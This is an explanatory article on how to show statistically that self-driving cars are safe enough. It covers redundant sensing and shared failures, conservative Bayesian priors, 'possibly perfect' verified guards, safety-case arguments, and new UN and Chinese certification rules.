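Suppose a car has two sensing systems, each with a chance *p* of missing a danger in any hour, and the car crashes only if both miss it. If the misses are independent, both occur with probability *p*². This probability is 10⁻⁹ when *p* is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, or one miss per 32,000 hours. Showing this with the zero-failure bound requires about 95,000 hours without a miss, compared with 3 billion hours for testing the combined system directly. For any target rate *r*, the requirement falls from 3/*r* hours to 3/√*r*.

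A car that braked whenever either system detected a danger would also brake for every false alarm, which is risky at high speed with another car behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore use three systems and let the majority decide. The car then misses a danger only if at least two systems miss it. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of this is at most 3*p*², where *p* is each system's chance of making the error. The same limit applies to false alarms, so the total chance of error is at most 6*p*². To meet the target, each system must make each kind of error less than once per 77,000 hours, and showing that takes about 232,000 hours of driving. That still requires a few hundred cars, rather than millions, driving for about a year at ordinary private mileage.

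The calculation is cautious in one way, because it counts two misses in the same hour as simultaneous, even though two misses half an hour apart would do no harm.

### Causes that the sensors share

The systems don't have to be fully independent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow the chance of two errors together to be up to *c* times what it would be if the errors were independent, which makes the total 6*cp*². If *c* is 100, the required data grows tenfold, to 2.3 million hours. But testing each system separately gives no information about *c*.

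Bad weather could make *c* that large even if no single event blinds two systems. Suppose 1% of driving hours are foggy and all the misses happen in fog. Each system's chance of a miss in a foggy hour is then 100*p*, and the chance that both miss is 10,000*p*². Averaged over all hours, the chance that both miss is 100*p*².

A direct shared cause is worse. Suppose each of two systems misses a danger once per 77,000 hours, and once per 10 million hours a single cause, such as mud across the front of the car, a wrong map or a labelling mistake in training data that both use, makes them miss the same danger. These shared misses make up less than 1% of each system's misses, but they make the car miss a danger 100 times as often as the target allows. Removing all the other misses would not bring the car within the target. To meet it, fewer than about one in 13,000 of each system's misses could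 have a cause shared with the other.

A test of the recommended size, 232,000 hours, has about a 98% chance of missing a failure that occurs once per 10 million hours. Showing directly that shared failures occur less than once per billion hours takes 3 billion hours of driving, which the second sensor was meant to avoid.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue from physics that the systems' failures are nearly independent. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog and snow affect both cameras and laser scanners, but cameras tend to miss objects and scanners tend to detect objects that aren't there. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that the affected systems would make the car drive slowly in such weather, so a false alarm would be less dangerous. These are good reasons to expect few shared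 failures from weather, but they don't cover mistakes in a common map or training set, and they don't give a value for *c*. The square-root reduction is real, but most of the evidence for one failure per billion hours has to come from the argument for independence rather than from the 100,000 hours.

The recordings also become somewhat weaker evidence as engineers reuse them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose rechecking the sensing software against recorded data after every major update. If engineers fix each miss they find and then rerun the same recordings, they will eventually find no misses, but they will have selected the software for passing that test. The zero-failure bound requires recordings that engineers did not use to make the fixes.

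### Confidence before the first mile

The zero-failure bound does not include evidence of safety from how engineers designed the car. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, use *conservative Bayesian inference* to include that evidence.

Bayesian inference starts with a *prior*, a probability for each possible crash rate, and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. When there are few or no crashes, the result depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a precise probability for every possible rate. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask mainly for one number, the developer's confidence *θ*, before road testing, that the car's crash rate is no higher than an engineering goal *ε*. Many priors are consistent with that number, and the method uses the one that gives the developer's claim the least support.

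Suppose the claim is that the death rate is below *p*, which is higher than *ε*, and that nobody has died in *n* miles. The least favourable prior gives probability *θ* to a car exactly at the goal and the rest to a car only just worse than *p*, which is the unsafe car that is hardest to detect. Every mile without a death favours the better car slightly, and after *n* miles the odds have risen by a factor of about *e* to the power (*p* − *ε*)*n*. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the distance required is:

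*n* = ln(19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*) / (*p* − *ε*)

Zhao and colleagues took *p* to be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and set a goal 100 times lower. The first and last rows of the table show their results, and the formula gives the other rows.

| Confidence in the goal before road testing | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
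| 10% | 476 million |

RAND's figure for the same claim was 275 million miles, so a developer who is 90% confident that the goal is met needs only a quarter of that. A developer who is 50% confident needs nearly as many miles as RAND's figure, and one who is less confident needs more.

The saving disappears after one death. By the same method, a developer with 90% prior confidence then needs about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million by RAND's method. Under what is now the least favourable prior, a good car almost never kills anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car is bad. The strength of that evidence depends on the lowest death rate the developer considers possible, a number nobody can measure. Zhao and colleagues use one death per 10¹⁵ miles, and raising this to one per 10¹² would reduce the requirement to about 920 million miles.

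The more serious difficulty is justifying 90% confidence that the whole car, on real roads, kills people at a hundredth of the human rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety system that doesn't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. But a proof supports the 90% only as far as its assumptions hold. If the developer sees a 20% chance that the assumptions about pedestrians fail too often for the car to meet the goal, the confidence *θ* can't exceed 80%, and the required driving distance more than doubles. Zhao and colleagues describe supporting such strong prior beliefs as an unsolved problem.

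Their approach may also help with software updates. If a verified safety system largely determines the crash rate, the rate may stay about the same when the learned controller changes, which would justify counting miles driven before the update. They call this a first approximation, because a new controller can make different mistakes and the safety system may not catch them equally well.

### "Possibly perfect" components

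Two components can fail together, however different they are, unless one of them has no faults. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby built on this in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012). They considered a complex component that certainly has faults, backed up by one so simple and well analysed that it may have none. A learned controller with a small proved guard fits this description.

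1. Let *p* be the chance that the controller gives a dangerous command in a given hour.
2. Let *q* be the probability that the guard is imperfect, meaning that it has at least one relevant fault.
3. If the guard is perfect, it blocks every dangerous command.
4. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails whenever the controller does.
5. The chance of an unblocked dangerous command is then at most *p* × *q*.

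Multiplying two sensors' failure rates requires assuming that they fail independently on the road. Here, whether the guard has a fault is fixed before the car sets off, so multiplying known values of *p* and *q* is justified. If the controller gives a dangerous command once per 10,000 hours and there is a 1% chance that the guard is imperfect, the limit is one unblocked dangerous command per million hours. A guard that works 99% of the time doesn't guarantee this limit, because its failures could occur in exactly the situations that the controller also gets wrong.

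This one-in-a-million figure is an average over two possibilities. Every car in a fleet runs the same guard, so there is a 99% chance that all the guards are perfect and a 1% chance that the guard in every car could let through a dangerous command once every 10,000 hours. A regulator might reasonably care more about the second possibility than about the average.

People may also be wrong about *p* and *q* for the same reason, such as a mistaken requirement that misled both the testers and the provers. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a further probability to the product. Because this probability is added rather than multiplied, it can easily be the largest part of the total.

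For a car, a guard can be "perfect" only relative to the world model. Its code may well have no faults, but some drivers brake harder than the assumed 8 m/s². The safety argument must therefore also add the chance that an assumption fails. Proof can make *q* small, and most of the remaining risk then comes from the assumptions.

In notes on SRI International's website, Rushby describes how confidence in a possibly perfect system can grow through use. If assurance gives 90% confidence that the system has no faults, and it has completed *m* independent trials without a failure, people can be reasonably confident of another 10*m* trials without one. Without the prior confidence, they could barely expect another *m*. After the next failure-free period, they can extend the number of trials they are confident about tenfold again.

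The tenfold extension makes the clean trials look more valuable than they are. In the worst case, the chance of surviving another *m* trials is about 97%, and the chance of surviving another 10*m* is about 93%. The original 90% confidence already guaranteed at least a 90% chance of surviving any number of trials, so most of the trust comes from the assurance, and the clean trials add a few percentage points.

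Rushby developed this view for aircraft software, and he doesn't think it carries over easily to cars, because self-driving cars will have some fatal crashes even if they are acceptably safe, and confidence in their design will be lower. He describes the current approach as all experience and no prior assurance. He suggests letting learned software build a description of the surroundings and having ordinary, verifiable software choose the actions. He acknowledges that showing the description is accurate is itself an unsolved problem, but he still counts this approach as progress.

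### Deductive steps and doubtful evidence

A safety case has to combine these probabilities with proofs, test results and expert judgement. Rushby regards it as a tree, with evidence at the tips of the branches and the main claim at the root. He wants people to judge the evidence by how well it supports the claim next to it. Every step from that claim to the root should then be deductive, usually in the form "if all of these are true, then so is this".

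A formal proof is one item of evidence in a safety argument. Other parts of the argument must cover what the proof can't, including whether the proof tool is sound and whether the engineers installed the version they verified.

A driving record can also go into the argument tree, as long as the safety case states the premise that future driving will resemble the recorded driving. A reviewer can then ask whether that premise holds in snow or after the next software update.

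A doubt remains after it is written down as a premise, and small doubts add up. If a safety case relies on 50 premises, each 99% certain, the chance that at least one is false is about 40% if the doubts are independent, and up to 50% if they aren't. The deductive steps between the premises don't reduce this chance. Rushby proposes working until no remaining doubt could change the verdict. That may be feasible for a small guard, but learned perception can be expected to make some mistakes, so its premises have to include error rates.

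Assurance 2.0, a later approach that Rushby helped develop, is less strict. It requires that safety cases be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary" (quoted in Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024, *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance*).

### Scoring confidence in assumptions

Herd and colleagues also propose a way to calculate how doubt about an assumption affects the main claim. They use *subjective logic*, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, three numbers that add up to 1. After *r* successes and *s* failures in tests, belief is *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief is *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(*r* + *s* + 2), which falls as the number of tests grows. Without tests, an expert's verdict such as "very likely, with high confidence" can be translated into the same three numbers.

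The example is a network that recognises construction signs so that a car on a motorway can return control to its driver. The analysis covers both whether the network works when the assumptions hold and what happens when they fail. Each lower limit in the table is the bottom of a 95% interval.

| Claim | Evidence | Expected value | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera and weather are as specified | Expert judgement | 91% | 78% |
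| If they are, the network recognises the signs | 500 of 510 test images | 98% | 96% |
| If they aren't, the system detects this and switches off | None | 50% | 2.5% |
| The function meets its safety requirement | Calculated from the above | 98% | 90% |

The 98% that Herd and colleagues calculate looks too high. Ordinary probability gives 0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5, or about 94%. Their result consists of 89% belief, 2% disbelief and 9% uncertainty, and it reaches 98% only if nearly all of the uncertainty counts as success. Counting half of the uncertainty as success also gives about 94%.

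The structure is still useful because it shows a developer which parts to improve. A network that recognised every sign would raise the 94% to only about 96%. A monitor that switched the system off in 99% of the cases where the assumptions failed would raise it to 98%. But the 91% affects the result most, and it came from an expert's phrase. Herd and colleagues, citing research by Graydon and Holloway, acknowledge that no formalism can guarantee the confidence it computes. Even a correct score of 98% would be far from the failure rates that driving requires.

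### What developers and regulators use

Waymo published its approach to safety cases in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* in 2023, when its cars had driven far fewer rider-only miles than today. The company had to decide that its cars were ready before it could collect the crash record that now supports them. That record is therefore a test of the decision. The cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so the decision has held up well for common crashes. The recall over school buses shows that the release process also missed a dangerous fault.

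Mobileye has kept both RSS and redundant sensing. In 2024 it described a design in which a "guardian" component checks a primary component's output and switches to a fallback if the check fails. This extends the majority vote to outputs that aren't yes or no, such as the shape of a lane. As with the vote, one component can fail without harm, so the safety calculation depends on how often two fail together.

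Standards mostly specify what a safety argument must address and leave the choice of evidence to the manufacturer. The American standard UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists many topics it should cover, but sets no pass mark for driving. IEEE 2846 is narrower and lists assumptions about other road users.

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that, under new United Nations rules, auditors will examine the manufacturer's safety management, and simulators and other test environments will have to meet credibility criteria. A manufacturer will therefore at least have to show that its simulator is credible before using the results.

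The rules have two versions because countries belong to different agreements. Under one agreement, member countries accept each other's approvals, so a manufacturer can sell an approved car in all of them without further checks. The United States, Canada and China take part through the other agreement. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that an official told AFP he expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

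China has gone further in requiring tests by outsiders. Its mandatory standard GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on July 1, 2027, covers cars and goods vehicles that drive themselves, including those that still need a person ready to take over. It excludes automated parking. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes three checks: a review of the company's ability to manage safety, an audit of its safety documents, and confirmatory tests by a third party. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) adds that the testers must combine simulation, closed courses and public roads. Like the UN rules, the standard requires cars to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person.

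No practical number of confirmatory tests could establish a rate of one serious failure per million hours. But testers can check whether the car behaves as its safety documents claim, for instance by measuring how soon it brakes behind a car that stops suddenly. One clear failure would refute a premise of the safety case. In China, a draft traffic law submitted for review in August would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while the system was driving, according to 肖.

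The United States has no comparable national requirement yet, but the idea is under discussion there. In October 2026 NHTSA gave a UN working group a document that listed safety cases among its potential chapters, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

Monitoring in service may be the most useful of these requirements for a manufacturer that relies on proof. Connected Automated Driving reports that the UN rules require continuous monitoring and a safety data recorder in each car. A manufacturer could use these to count how often other drivers exceed the braking limit assumed in its proof, and revise that term of the sum before a violation causes a death.
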